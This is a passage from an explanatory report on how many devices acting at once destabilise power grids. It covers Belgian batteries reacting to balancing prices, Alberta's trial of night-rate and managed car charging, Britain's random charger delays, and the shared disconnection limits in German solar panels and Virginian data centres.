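If the neutral price is €80 and the reserve price is €200, the current formula gives €80 at an imbalance of 24 MW and €200 at 26 MW. The blended formula gives about €149 and €163, so a 2 MW change is much less likely to push the price past many batteries' thresholds at once.

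The third formula weights each reserve price by the volume activated. Suppose Elia uses 90 MW of automatic reserve at €150 and 10 MW of manual reserve at €400. The current formula gives €400, because it takes the higher price, while the weighted formula gives €175.

### Lower costs at first, then higher

With 200 MW of added batteries, the cost of balancing was about 12.5 per cent lower than at the start. This cost includes the reserves and the payments between Elia and the simulated batteries. It started at a little over €3,000 per quarter-hour, so the saving was roughly €400 per quarter-hour, or about €14 million a year. The cost rose as more batteries were added, and from 450 MW it was higher than at the start.

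The 200 MW figure is arguably more important than the 450 MW figure for deciding how many batteries should follow the price. Between the two, the fleet as a whole still saves money, but each additional battery raises the cost.

The owners' profit per megawatt fell steeply up to about 200 MW and more slowly after that, but it was still positive above 450 MW. Lower profits may discourage some investment in new batteries, but owners who already have batteries still gain by following the price.

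The imbalances followed the same pattern as in the invented example. As more batteries took part, large one-minute imbalances became more common, while the quarter-hour averages barely changed. But imbalances above 150 MW became rarer with up to 200 MW of batteries, which explains much of the initial saving. With more battery capacity, the provisional prices also predicted the final price less reliably under the current and blended formulas.

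The owners' attitudes to risk also mattered. Once there were at least 100 MW of batteries, risk-averse owners earned more per megawatt than the medium group. Bruninx and colleagues suggest that their wider thresholds kept them out of situations where an overshoot was likely. When the researchers gave risk-neutral owners 60 per cent of the capacity, the cost rose much further, to around €5,000 per quarter-hour, compared with about €3,600 in the main case. The safe size of a fleet therefore depends on how readily its software reacts as well as on its capacity.

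The choice of formula made less difference. The current and blended formulas were cheaper with few batteries, and the weighted formula was cheapest from 300 MW upward, probably because extreme prices trigger more reactions, which is useful as long as the grid needs them. Under all three formulas, the cost first fell and then rose as battery capacity increased.

### How far the figures apply to today's grid

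The simulation leaves out reserves from other countries. Belgium joined the European platform for sharing automatic reserves in November 2024 and the one for manual reserves in May 2025 (ENTSO-E, 2026). Cheaper reserves from abroad could make an overshoot less expensive to correct, but Tolstrup and colleagues warn that cross-border prices could prompt companies to react even when the Belgian grid is balanced.

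The simulated operator also works in one-minute steps and activates reserves only after an imbalance occurs. Elia updates its automatic reserve every four seconds and orders most of its manual reserve before the quarter-hour starts, based on a forecast. These differences could raise or lower the cost, because faster correction limits the swings but an order based on a poor forecast can add to them.

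The batteries' thresholds come from 2022, a year Elia left out of its price analysis because of the energy crisis. Thresholds based on such extreme prices may be too wide for a normal year, in which case real batteries would react more often than the simulated ones. Real owners may also learn to hold back when they expect others to react. The imbalances Elia recorded in 2023 already include the response of companies that followed the price that year, so the 200 and 450 MW are added to an unknown existing amount.

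The figures are therefore better evidence that a turning point exists than of where it lies today. The simulated amounts are small compared with current plans. Belgium's largest battery, which opened in Navagne in September 2026, has a power of 150 MW (IO+, *Belgium's largest battery park officially opens in Navagne*, 2026), so three of that size would reach 450 MW. *A TSO's View on the Grid*, an Elia presentation (Gybels, 2025), puts requests to connect large batteries at about 30 GW in August 2025. Many of these projects may never go ahead, and only those that follow the balancing price would count towards the simulated total.

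### Gaming the price and learning from it

The simulated batteries follow a naive strategy. *Gaming Strategies in European Imbalance Settlement Mechanisms* (2025), by Karimi Madahi and colleagues, shows that a more sophisticated company in Belgium or the Netherlands could, in theory, profit by making the imbalance worse for a few minutes. This is possible because those few minutes can largely determine the price, while the company's payment depends on its average imbalance over the whole quarter-hour.

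Suppose the grid is short of power and the price is heading for €150 per MWh. A company that discharges a 60 MW battery for the whole quarter-hour delivers 15 MWh and earns €2,250. If it instead charges the battery for the first three minutes and discharges it for the other twelve, it delivers a net 9 MWh. If the extra shortage at the start raises the final price to €300, the company earns €2,700 and has more energy left in the battery. In this example, charging first earns more whenever it raises the price above €250. The company still appears to have helped the grid, because it delivered more energy than it took over the quarter-hour.

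Elia's *"Real-time price" design note II* (2025) explains that sudden jumps in the price formula could encourage owners of fast equipment to create or worsen an imbalance early in the quarter-hour and correct their position afterwards.

Researchers have also developed controllers that predict how their own actions will move the price. Some use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its strategy by trial and error. A controller that accounts for its own effect should overshoot less than one with fixed thresholds, but it is also better able to find a trick like the one above. Bruninx and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly studied a single company pursuing its own best result, so this work doesn't show what happens when many such controllers operate together.

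Elia has started to test that question with what it calls self-learning bots. Each bot represents a company with equipment similar to a battery, and the bots don't communicate. Every minute they see the system imbalance as it was two minutes earlier and choose how much power to supply or take. At the end of the quarter-hour, each bot receives a reward or penalty:

reward = final price × the bot's average position

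The bots first act at random and record the results, then adjust their strategies to earn as much as they can. Elia runs the test with different price formulas to see what behaviour each encourages. The design note includes some early graphs, but Elia had not yet chosen a formula. The bots receive only the imbalance, not the provisional price that real companies receive, and Elia lists this as something to improve. Still, the test accounts for several companies adapting at once, which the fixed thresholds of Bruninx and colleagues do not.

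### Dutch and German practice

Most European countries now settle imbalances at a single price, and three use separate prices, according to Compass Lexecon's *Assessment of the Imbalance Settlement Harmonisation Methodology* (2026). Even among neighbours, the details differ in ways that affect how batteries behave. Tolstrup and colleagues compared the rules as they stood at the end of 2024:

| | Belgium | Netherlands | Germany |
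|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the schedule to help the grid | Encouraged | Encouraged | Not formally allowed |
| Main basis of the price | The more extreme of the average automatic price and the last manual price | The most extreme automatic price in any four-second step | The average price of all activated reserves |
| Prices per quarter-hour | One | One, or two if the operator has activated reserves in both directions | One |
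| Publication of the price | Provisional price every minute, confirmed later | Final price within about an hour | Final price after more than a week |

The Dutch use of two prices penalises overshooting. If the operator has had to use reserves in both directions, companies with a shortage pay the high price and companies with a surplus receive the low one. In the 15-minute example above, the battery owners supplied power on balance, so they would receive the low price. This removes the reward for swinging the grid back and forth, but it also penalises a company that did help. The Dutch price depends on the most extreme four-second step, so a very short spike can set it for the whole quarter-hour.

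In Germany, companies can't see the imbalance price until long after the imbalance, and the rules don't formally allow them to deviate from their schedules to help the grid. Tolstrup and colleagues still find strong signs that they do. They argue that a single imbalance price creates the incentive regardless of the law, and that a ban is hard to enforce. To an outsider, a deliberate deviation can look much like a forecasting error.

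German companies have to forecast the state of the grid themselves, which favours large firms with good data and makes their actions harder for the operator to foresee. Even so, the volume of automatic and manual reserves that Germany contracts has halved since 2008, while its wind and solar capacity has grown sixfold. Researchers mostly attribute the fall in reserves to active short-term trading, better forecasts and cooperation among the country's four system operators. Implicit balancing may also have helped, but the available figures are not enough to separate its effect from the others.

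### Smoother prices and better timing

One of Elia's five main aims for a new price formula is to discourage swings within the quarter-hour. Elia wants the price to change when something unexpected happens, such as a power station failing, but not to jump because the imbalance has crossed an arbitrary threshold. It also wants the price to reflect average conditions more accurately. By its own count, the final price did not reflect them in 8 per cent of quarter-hours in 2023, often because a brief peak had required expensive reserves.

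Finland has adopted a smoother price. From 1 June 2026, its operator, Fingrid, weights the prices of the two types of reserve by volume when it uses both in the main direction of the imbalance (*Change in determining the imbalance price for balance responsible parties*, 2026). The simulation by Bruninx and colleagues suggests that a similar formula would save Belgium some money if the battery fleet were large. But it would weaken the incentive to help in a real shortage and would not prevent the batteries from all reacting at once.

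Elia intended to propose a new formula in 2026. In June, Claeys announced none and still described a system that combines instructed reserves with companies' own reactions. In its *Summer Outlook 2026*, Elia also counts on both to cope with unexpected solar surpluses. European rules leave the choice largely to Elia. ENTSO-E, the association of European system operators, concluded in *TSOs' Assessment of the Imbalance Settlement Harmonisation Methodology* (2026) that countries did not need to adopt identical methods.

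Changing when and how Elia publishes the price might help more than changing the formula. Elia gives the example of an imbalance that rises and falls in a smooth wave and averages zero over the quarter-hour. The provisional price covers only the minutes so far, so its signal is strong during the first half of the wave and then fades, even though the grid needs no help on average. A good forecast of the final price would stay steady throughout.

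Elia published such forecasts in a trial from September to November 2024 and plans to introduce them permanently, starting two minutes before each quarter-hour. They would reduce reactions to brief peaks, but every company would see the same forecast. If it predicts a shortage without accounting for the batteries that will respond, those batteries may turn the shortage into a surplus. Elia would therefore have to predict the reaction to its own forecast, and a small error in its estimate of the battery fleet's size could matter.

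A longer delay would not be safer, because batteries that react to a price from five minutes ago have more time to overshoot than those that react to one from two minutes ago. If Elia published nothing until afterwards, small companies would probably react less, but large ones could still forecast the price, as they do in Germany. Very frequent publication also favours automated responses and can add to overshoots, according to Tolstrup and colleagues. Shortening the delay while making the signal steadier seems more promising than withholding information.

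### Slower responses and instructed reserves

Bruninx and colleagues suggest that the operator could require batteries to follow a certain pattern when they respond, for example by changing their power gradually. A simplified calculation shows why this helps. If the price follows the current imbalance with a fixed delay, the batteries keep increasing their output for the length of that delay after the grid has reached balance. Unless they reach full power first:

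overshoot = rate of change × delay

If the 300 MW fleet takes five minutes to reach full power, its output rises by 60 MW a minute. With a two-minute delay, the 100 MW shortage then becomes a surplus of 120 MW rather than 200 MW. If full power takes ten minutes, the surplus is only 60 MW. If the fleet then doubles in size under the same ten-minute limit, the surplus returns to 120 MW. The operator would therefore have to tighten the limit as the fleet grows.

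Slower batteries are also less useful when a power station fails. Elia is nevertheless considering such limits, according to Tolstrup and colleagues, and ENTSO-E (2025) has recommended them for large-scale storage.

Bruninx and colleagues also mention penalties for equipment that contributes to a large overshoot. These would give owners a reason to consider what others will do, but they could be hard to apply fairly. In the first example, 300 MW of batteries discharged when 100 MW would have balanced the grid. All of them behaved identically, so Elia could not single out the 200 MW that caused the surplus. It could spread the penalty over all of them, but it would then need to measure each battery's power minute by minute, whereas settlement requires only a quarter-hour average.

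Elia would rather have large batteries join the automatic reserve, where it decides the total response. Tolstrup and colleagues report that Belgian plants above 25 MW must already offer Elia all their flexibility, while owners of smaller plants may choose whether to do so. Elia may still not use a battery that must be offered, since the owner may ask a high price. Elia therefore wants the reserve to pay better than following the balancing price.

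To test this, Elia uses 2023 data to compare what a 25 MW battery would earn in each role under the candidate formulas. The battery either offers its power to the automatic reserve at €150 above the day-ahead price or reacts on its own when the balancing price is €100 above the day-ahead price. The comparison understates the appeal of the reserve because it leaves out the historically substantial fee that reserve owners receive for being available. It also uses past prices, which would have been different if many batteries had reacted to them.

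Some equipment will probably stay outside the reserves however much they pay. A factory may be willing to cut its consumption at a very high price, but only when its order book allows, a condition that is hard to express in a binding offer. Elia also expects many small, fast devices on local networks to keep reacting to the price, and it is working to make the reserves easier for them to join.

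## Electric cars charging on cheap night rates

The Belgian batteries overshoot because they react to a price that is already minutes old. Drivers on a night tariff know their cheap hours months ahead, but those hours start at the same time for all of them. A field experiment in Alberta, Canada, found that a small reward for charging in cheap hours roughly halved charging at other times but raised the peak demand of a group of ten cars by 24 per cent. To counter this effect, Britain uses a random delay in the charger, which makes demand rise more slowly but does little to lower the peak.

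### How a cheap period creates a new peak

A time-of-use tariff charges more for electricity during the hours when demand is usually high and less at other times. Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, report that in 2023, 45 per cent of American residential customers lived in the area of a utility that offered such a tariff. In those areas, 14 per cent of customers had a time-varying rate, up from 3 per cent in 2015.

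Electric cars suit such a tariff because they are usually parked all night and need only a few hours of charging. Most let the owner schedule charging through an app, and many apps can pick the cheap hours automatically. Cars that used to start charging when their drivers came home, some at five and some at nine, then all start when the cheap period begins. Among drivers in 14 large American cities who reported having a time-of-use rate, charging peaked at midnight, when many of those rates drop to their lowest.

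Before the Alberta experiment began, each car drew about 22 kWh on days when it charged at home, which takes about 3.3 hours at the maximum rate of 6.7 kW. The average over all days was about 10 kWh per car, so each car charged at home on roughly 45 per cent of days.

If the start times of ten such cars are spread evenly between 5 and 11 p.m., the chance that a particular car is charging at 10 p.m. is 0.45 × 3.3 ÷ 6, or about 25 per cent. The chance that at least four are charging then is 22 per cent. If all ten instead wait for a cheap period that starts at 10 p.m., each has a 45 per cent chance of charging just after the hour. The chance that at least four are charging at once rises to 73 per cent, although the cars use no more electricity than before.

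Drivers seem to shift their charging times for money. In an earlier experiment, *Show Me the Money! A Field Experiment on Electric Vehicle Charge Timing*, Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2025) found that payments cut charging in peak hours by 49 per cent, while information about the benefits to society had no discernible effect. When the payments stopped, drivers went back to their old habits. The shift to cheap hours and any new peak that comes with it therefore last only as long as the price difference.

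### The national system and the street transformer

Moving charging from the evening to the night usually helps the national system. Other demand is low at night, so power stations and transmission lines have spare capacity. The move also lowers the evening peak, which determines how many power stations and lines a country needs. The charging peak has to grow very large before it exceeds the old evening peak nationally. The sudden start of charging is a separate problem, because power stations and reserves have to keep up with the jump in demand.

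A street transformer has much less spare capacity. In North America it often serves fewer than a dozen homes, and a home charger can draw up to ten times as much power as a typical household device. Early owners also tend to live near one another, so a street can have many electric cars even when the country has few.

Bailey and colleagues explain the risk with a formula that Boiteux and Stasi published in 1964 for choosing the size of a transformer:

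capacity needed = sum over all homes of (average peak demand + λ × K × σ)

Here σ is how much a home's demand varies, K is how closely its demand rises and falls with that of the whole street, and λ is a safety margin. A charger raises σ because it can draw 5 to 12 kW on its own, while demand in a home without one may vary between 0.5 and 5 kW during a day. A time-of-use tariff can raise K by giving the chargers a common starting time.

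If K is the ordinary correlation between one home's demand and the street's total, then K is 1 ÷ √10, or 0.32, for ten similar homes with independent demand. K rises to 0.74 if the correlation between any two homes is 0.5, and to 1 if demand in all ten rises and falls together. A common starting time could therefore as much as triple the second part of the formula, even if each home's peak demand stays the same.

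A transformer can briefly carry up to twice its rated load without causing a power cut, but frequent or long overloads wear it out early. Replacements have become expensive and slow to obtain. Bailey and colleagues cite a forecast that the United States will need 160 to 260 per cent more transformer capacity by 2050.

The effect depends on how many drivers follow the tariff. *Smart charging without rebound peaks* reviews a simulation of a South Australian network with 56 transformers, in which 80 per cent of households had an electric car. When a quarter of the owners timed their charging to the cheap period, which began at about 1 a.m., the highest transformer load on the peak day fell from 133 to 125 per cent of capacity. On average days, however, the new night-time spike raised the highest load.

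### The experiment in Alberta

Most earlier research on this problem used simulations, which have to assume how drivers will respond. Bailey and colleagues recorded what real drivers did. They worked with FortisAlberta, which runs more than 60 per cent of Alberta's distribution network, and Optiwatt, an American company whose app monitors and schedules charging. Drivers joined in early 2023 and received 50 Canadian dollars for enrolling and 100 for completing the programme. After several months of monitoring, the researchers assigned 202 cars to three groups at random, keeping cars from the same household together:

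- The control group, with 62 cars, stayed on a flat rate and received no new messages.
- The time-of-use group, with 70 cars, earned 3.5 Canadian cents for each kWh charged at home from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. or from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. This lowered the price by about 19 per cent in those hours.
- The managed group, also with 70 cars, earned 3.5 cents for all home charging but let Optiwatt change its timing. Drivers set a charge level and a departure time, and they could press "Charge Now" to override the schedule if they gave up that day's reward.

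The rewards began on 5 July 2023, and the data end on 13 December. Electric cars were still too rare in Alberta for ten of them to share a real transformer, so the researchers created virtual ones, each with ten cars from the same group. They gave each virtual transformer a random capacity of 12 to 24 kW every day and subtracted the typical demand of ten homes. The remaining capacity was enough for one to three chargers at a time. Drivers in the control and time-of-use groups didn't know about these transformers. For the managed group, Optiwatt's software scheduled charging within the transformers' limits unless the cars would otherwise not be ready in time.

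The researchers calculated each effect as

(change in the treated group) − (change in the control group)

which removes changes that affected everyone, such as colder weather. Their measure of overload is the energy above the transformer's limit in each hour. In the table, "off-peak" means the 12 hours in which the time-of-use group earned its reward, and "peak" means the other 12.

| Effect | Time-of-use reward | Managed charging |
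|---|---|---|
| Charging per car, peak hours | −48% | −11% (may be chance) |
| Charging per car, off-peak hours | +54% | +13% (may be chance) |
| Overload, peak hours | −70% | −66% |
| Overload, off-peak hours | +133% | −20% (may be chance) |
| Average maximum demand of a ten-car group, compared with the control group | +24% | −17% |

The time-of-use group charged less in the evening until 10 p.m. and much more afterwards. Its overloads jumped at the start of the cheap period and stayed clearly higher until the early morning. In several of those hours, the increase was larger than the largest hourly reduction in the evening. The managed group's charging changed much less. It rose slightly between 7 and 9 a.m., perhaps because the cars warmed their batteries before leaving.

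The figure of 133 per cent is uncertain because there were only 21 virtual transformers. A method suited to so few groups gives a 95 per cent range of about 42 to 224 per cent.

It also applies only to off-peak hours. Over all 24 hours, the average overload on a virtual transformer in the time-of-use group rose by 10 per cent, from about 21.9 to 24.1 kWh a day, which may not be a real change. The reward therefore moved the overloads to the night without clearly adding to their total. Under managed charging, the average overload fell to about 11.5 kWh a day, a drop of 47 per cent.

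Maximum demand is stronger evidence against the tariff because it doesn't depend on the limits the researchers chose. If a street with ordinary charging needed a 40 kW transformer, the same percentages would mean about 50 kW with the reward and 33 kW with managed charging. When the researchers regrouped the cars under virtual transformers serving two to ten cars each, the gap between the time-of-use and control groups widened as the number of cars grew.

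Managed charging also reduced overloads by nearly as much as the reward did while moving far less charging. The reward moved about 2 kWh of charging per ten cars out of each peak hour, and overloads in those hours fell by 0.77 kWh. Managed charging moved only about 0.5 kWh, and overloads fell by 0.72 kWh. The software could let cars take turns within the evening, so it didn't need to move them all to the night.

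The tariff, however, helped the national system more than managed charging did. The managed group kept charging in the evening whenever its virtual transformers had room, because the software did not account for the state of the wider grid. Bailey and colleagues suggest that managed charging could account for both the transformers and the wider grid, but their experiment did not test this.

### How drivers responded to outside control

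Drivers in the managed group overrode 44 of 5,743 managed charging sessions at home, or less than 1 per cent. But this figure covers only the drivers who stayed, and those who disliked the arrangement could leave.

Twenty managed cars dropped out, compared with 9 in the time-of-use group and 3 in the control group. Nine of the 20 were Teslas that lost their connection to the app. Tesla did not support outside apps for most of the experiment, and repeated attempts to reach its system locked some users out until they reset their passwords. This affected the managed group most because managed charging needed more frequent contact with the cars. Without these nine cars, the dropout rates of the managed and time-of-use groups were statistically indistinguishable, although the drivers who didn't bother to reconnect may have been less happy with the programme.

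To check whether the dropouts had distorted the results, the researchers assumed that each missing car behaved like a random control car. Managed charging then reduced evening overloads by 0.62 kWh an hour instead of 0.72. Its advantage over the time-of-use reward at night hardly changed.

After the experiment, the researchers offered managed charging to the 59 drivers still in the control group, with a one-time payment of $0, $75 or $150. Thirty-five replied, and all but one accepted, regardless of the payment. Six months later, 28 of the 34 were still taking part. This suggests that people who had already spent most of a year in a charging study were quite willing to accept managed charging, but it is weaker evidence about drivers who would never install the app.

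### How far the results apply elsewhere

Random assignment makes the comparison between the groups reliable, but the absolute size of the overloads depends on the study's design. The researchers chose tight transformer limits more often so that the managed group's software would have to act. They also used one typical pattern for the homes' other electricity use. The effects were in the same direction on days with generous limits, but smaller.

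Real neighbours may have more similar routines than randomly grouped drivers. When the researchers regrouped the cars by charging habits, average overloads rose slightly in both the control and time-of-use groups, and the effect of the reward stayed about the same. The participants were volunteers, and 85 per cent of the cars were Teslas, but the participants' daily charging and peak power were close to those of Optiwatt users in nine American cities. The experiment ended in mid-December, before the coldest part of an Alberta winter.

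The reward was small compared with ordinary tariffs, where peak and off-peak prices differed by 10 Canadian cents in British Columbia, 22 in Ontario and as much as 50 on one Californian tariff for electric cars. Bailey and colleagues therefore expect larger effects in practice.

They also argue that a price that changes every hour would make the problem worse, because there would be fewer cheap hours to charge in. Hirth's battery simulations suggest otherwise if the price responds to demand, but a national price does not reflect conditions on a particular street.

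Electricity prices can reflect local grid conditions if someone measures them. Hirth describes a field experiment by Brinkel and colleagues at public charging stations in Utrecht. The charging company scheduled cars according to day-ahead prices plus a network charge that depended on the load on the local transformer. It also capped how much cars could charge at the lower rates, to avoid a delayed peak. Transformers were congested 1.3 per cent of the time, compared with 1.6 per cent under uncontrolled charging. The improvement was modest, but the scheme avoided the new peak that a plain night rate tends to create.

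### Britain's random delay

In *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021*, the UK Government requires new private charge points in Britain to wait for a random time before they start charging. This remedy needs no information about other cars. Most of the rules took effect on 30 June 2022, according to the official guidance (2022). They exclude public charge points and rapid ones of 50 kW or more.

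The regulations also encourage night charging. A charge point must come with default charging hours outside the weekday peaks, which run from 8 to 11 a.m. and from 4 to 10 p.m. The owner can accept, change or remove these hours on first use or later. If many manufacturers chose 10 p.m. as the start, all the owners who kept the default would begin together. The random delay limits this risk:

- **Default length.** The charge point picks a new delay each time, to the nearest second, of up to 600 seconds (10 minutes).
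- **Maximum length.** It must be capable of a delay of up to 1,800 seconds (30 minutes), and the upper limit must be adjustable remotely.
- **When it applies.** The delay comes before any start of charging and before any increase or decrease in the charging rate.
- **Who may override it.** The owner can cancel the delay each time, and it also doesn't apply if another user of the charge point has overridden it. The charge point must block an override that could endanger health or safety.
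- **Exceptions.** No delay applies if the session has already had an equivalent one, or while the charge point provides what the regulations call response services to the grid.

The exception for response services is necessary because a charger that waits ten minutes would be useless as a fast reserve. The right to cancel the delay is unlikely to weaken the rule much at night, when most drivers are asleep and a few minutes make no difference to them. Drivers who need to leave soon are more likely to use it.

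### What the delay does to the ramp and the peak

One million 7 kW chargers draw 7 GW when they are all on. If they start evenly over ten minutes, demand rises by 700 MW a minute, and if they start evenly over 30 minutes, it rises by about 233 MW a minute. Both rates are higher than the average of 136 MW a minute during California's record three-hour ramp, though the rise is much shorter.

The delay still helps. On the earlier illustrative grid, with 200 gigajoules of rotational energy, 7 GW of new demand at once would push the frequency 0.2 Hz below its target in about a quarter of a second if nothing responded, which is too quick even for Britain's half-second reserve. If the starts were spread over ten minutes, the same fall would take about 17 seconds, and over 30 minutes, about 29 seconds. In practice, the operator would also know when the cheap period begins and could have power stations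 ready.

Random delays spread the start times of so many chargers almost evenly. Halfway through the delay period, about 500,000 of the million chargers would be on, and the number would be within 1,000 of that about 95 per cent of the time. The chargers don't need to communicate or have a count of the others.

The peak is another matter. If each car charges for three hours, all of them are still charging when the last one starts after 10 or 30 minutes, so demand reaches the full 7 GW. Random delays worked better for the simulated fridges of Nardelli and Kühnlenz, where the aim was to stop the appliances from switching in step. A delay reduces the peak only if it can be longer than the charging time, and then

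peak = number of chargers × power of each × (charging time ÷ longest delay)

In an eight-hour cheap period, a car that needs three hours of charging has to start within the first five to finish at the low price. Spreading the starts evenly over those five hours would lower the peak to 7 × 3 ÷ 5, or 4.2 GW. A scheduler could lower it further, to 2.6 GW, by spreading the 21 GWh that the million cars need evenly over all eight hours.

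| How the cars start | Rise in demand | Highest demand |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | Immediate | 7 GW |
| Random delay of up to 10 minutes | 700 MW a minute | 7 GW |
| Random delay of up to 30 minutes | 233 MW a minute | 7 GW |
| Random delay of up to 5 hours | 23 MW a minute | 4.2 GW |
| Charging scheduled evenly over 8 hours | As slow as the scheduler chooses | 2.6 GW |

If four cars on a street start charging within ten minutes of each other and each charges for three hours, they all draw power through the same transformer for almost the whole time. Britain's rule therefore protects the system operator from a sudden jump in demand but does almost nothing to reduce the load on the local network.

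Managed charging can reduce the ramp and the peak, but the scheduler needs data on when each driver will leave, how much energy the car needs and which transformer serves it. It also needs a reliable connection to the car, which can be hard to maintain, as the password problems in Alberta showed. Cars could instead coordinate their charging times by repeatedly exchanging plans, or the network company could send each home a limit on its power. Either approach would leave more decisions with the owner.

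### New British rules for appliances and the firms that control them

The UK government plans to extend the random delay to other devices. Its consultation *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2025) proposed a single set of rules for charge points, electric heating and home batteries, with a random delay of up to ten minutes "where there is a risk of herding". The accompanying draft, *The Energy Smart Appliances Regulations 2026*, would replace the 2021 regulations. The delay would apply to charge points six months after the government makes the new regulations, and to heating appliances and batteries from 31 December 2027. Users could still override the delay, according to the government's impact assessment.

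The extension would cover home batteries on night tariffs, such as those in Britain that raised grid imports at 2 a.m. It would make that peak start more gradually but would not lower it. Heat pumps and storage heaters that run in the same cheap hours would add to the load, so a delay long enough for today's cars may be too short for a larger number of devices.

The government wants that fleet to grow. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2026), its response to a consultation on licensing, gives a target of 10 to 12 GW of flexible consumer demand by 2030. If 12 GW switched on together with random delays of up to ten minutes, demand would rise by 1,200 MW a minute. Delays of up to 30 minutes would reduce that to 400 MW a minute, so it is useful to be able to lengthen the delay remotely. In August 2026 the department still described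 the appliance rules as forthcoming.

It also plans to license the firms that control these devices. One licence would cover companies that send signals to switch devices on or off or change their power, and another would cover companies that sign contracts with customers for this service. The conditions include cyber security, fair treatment and the customer's right to leave. The department intended to put the regulations before Parliament in autumn 2026, open applications in March 2027 and make the licence compulsory from March 2028.

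In a separate notice, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (2026) proposed a licence exemption for companies that control devices only for the customer's benefit and provide no services to network operators or wholesale traders. It reasoned that licensing should focus on activity that directly supports the electricity system.

The risk of herding, however, does not depend on why a firm controls the chargers. An app that starts charging a million cars when the cheap period begins, purely to save their owners money, might qualify for the exemption, yet it would add as much demand as an electricity supplier sending the same command. The random delay in each charger would be the main safeguard against a sudden jump in demand.

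The UK Government's *Large load controllers*, a factsheet updated in March 2026, sets out cyber security plans to bring firms that control at least 300 MW of smart appliances under existing rules for essential services. About 43,000 chargers of 7 kW would reach that threshold. The proposal should make it harder for an attacker to switch a large fleet of chargers on or off, but it does not require firms to coordinate their ordinary charging schedules with one another.

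## Identical disconnection settings in German solar panels and Virginian data centres

Car chargers start together at night because a tariff rewards it, but devices can also act together without any price, forecast or learning if they share a fixed rule and one event triggers it everywhere. German solar systems once had to switch off when the grid's frequency reached 50.2 Hz, and eventually about 9 GW of them could have shut down at the same moment. A study identified this hazard, and Germany fixed it before it caused a blackout. In Virginia, a shared rule took effect on 10 July 2024, when a fault on a single power line led data centres to move about 1,500 MW of load to their backup supplies.

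### A sensible rule for a few panels

Until 2011, solar systems in Germany switched off automatically at 50.2 Hz, according to *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page from the country's economics ministry (BMWi). This was a reasonable precaution while solar power was scarce, because losing a few rooftop systems would barely affect the grid. Switching off a generator when the frequency is high helps a little to restore the balance between supply and demand. An abnormal frequency can also be a sign that a fault has cut a few streets off from the main grid, and panels there might keep a wire live that a repair crew believes is dead.

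The limit stayed the same while the number of panels grew. The consultancy Ecofys calculated that about 9 GW of solar capacity would shut down abruptly if the frequency reached 50.2 Hz in sunny weather. Continental Europe's fastest reserve is about 3 GW, and all of it is in use once the frequency is 0.2 Hz from its 50 Hz target, the same point at which the panels would have switched off.

Suppose supply exceeds demand by 4 GW. The reserve absorbs 3 GW, and the remaining 1 GW pushes the frequency past 50.2 Hz. Switching off 1 GW of solar power would restore the balance, but all 9 GW switch off, which turns the 4 GW surplus into a 5 GW shortage. The reserve can cover only 3 GW of that, so the frequency keeps falling.

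The falling frequency could then reach another shared limit at 49.5 Hz, where many other small generators, including wind farms and biomass plants, disconnected. Every generator that disconnects at this limit worsens the power shortage, whereas the first panels to disconnect at 50.2 Hz at least help correct a surplus. The trade publication NS Energy reports that this lower limit became the subject of a further study in 2012.

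### The German retrofit

A German federal ordinance, the *Systemstabilitätsverordnung* (2012), came into force on 26 July 2012. It required network operators to reset solar systems larger than 10 kW so that they would disconnect in stages, according to *Systemstabilitätsverordnung in Kraft getreten* (2012) by BDEW, the German utility association.

The retrofit plan covered about 315,000 systems installed since September 2005. Most needed only an installer to update the software or change a setting, according to *Retrofitting of PV systems to solve 50.2 Hz problem planned* (2011). *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011), from the German grid engineers' forum FNN, put the cost at €65 million to €175 million, with some administrative costs still to be estimated. That is roughly €200 to €550 per system, which is high for a settings change but small compared with the cost of a blackout.

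The work took longer than planned because network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers all had to take part. They had retrofitted about 200,000 systems by August 2014, according to pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200,000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014).

Staggered limits help because each panel that switches off lowers the frequency that the others measure. Suppose the 9 GW of panels have limits spread evenly between 50.2 and 51.5 Hz, a range chosen for illustration. About 0.7 GW then switches off for every 0.1 Hz of increase. In the example above, the frequency stops rising at about 50.34 Hz, when 1 GW has switched off, and the other 8 GW keep running. Together, the panels remove about as much power as the grid needs them to, without communicating.

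Systems of 10 kW or less kept their old setting, which is safe as long as the reserves can replace their combined output. Since all of continental Europe shares one frequency, panels in other countries also contributed to the risk. NS Energy reports that Denmark and Italy, and perhaps Belgium and France, might have needed similar measures.

### Six voltage dips in Virginia

The data centres in Virginia responded to voltage rather than frequency. A short circuit on a transmission line, called a fault, lowers the voltage across the surrounding area until circuit breakers disconnect the line. Many faults, such as those caused by lightning, clear by themselves, so the breakers automatically reconnect the line after a pause. If the fault is still there, the voltage dips again and the breakers disconnect the line again.

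At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a device that protects a 230-kilovolt line from lightning failed and left a permanent fault. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, reconstructed what followed in NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. The breakers at the two ends of the line made three attempts each. The first attempts coincided, so the area had six dips in total:

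| Dip | Seconds after the first | Length in milliseconds | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 | The protective device fails |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 | Both ends reclose together |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 | Second attempt at end A |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 | Second attempt at end B |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 | Third attempt at end A |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 | Third attempt at end B |

During the dips, the voltage fell to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal. The six dips lasted about a third of a second in total, and the grid's protection worked correctly each time.

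Data centres use uninterruptible power supplies to keep running through such dips. Most of these supplies use batteries, which take over at once and can carry the load until the voltage recovers or diesel generators start. After a single dip, battery systems normally return the load to the grid automatically. Some sites instead use a flywheel coupled to a diesel engine, and an operator usually has to switch the load back manually.

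Many sites also had controls that counted the dips. Typically, on the third dip within one minute, the site moved to its backup supply and stayed there until someone reconnected it. Bauer (2025) described this as a "3 strikes you're out" philosophy in a NERC presentation, *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*.

The third dip came within 16 seconds of the first. About 1,260 MW, or 84 per cent of the total loss, left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours. No utility equipment had disconnected these customers.

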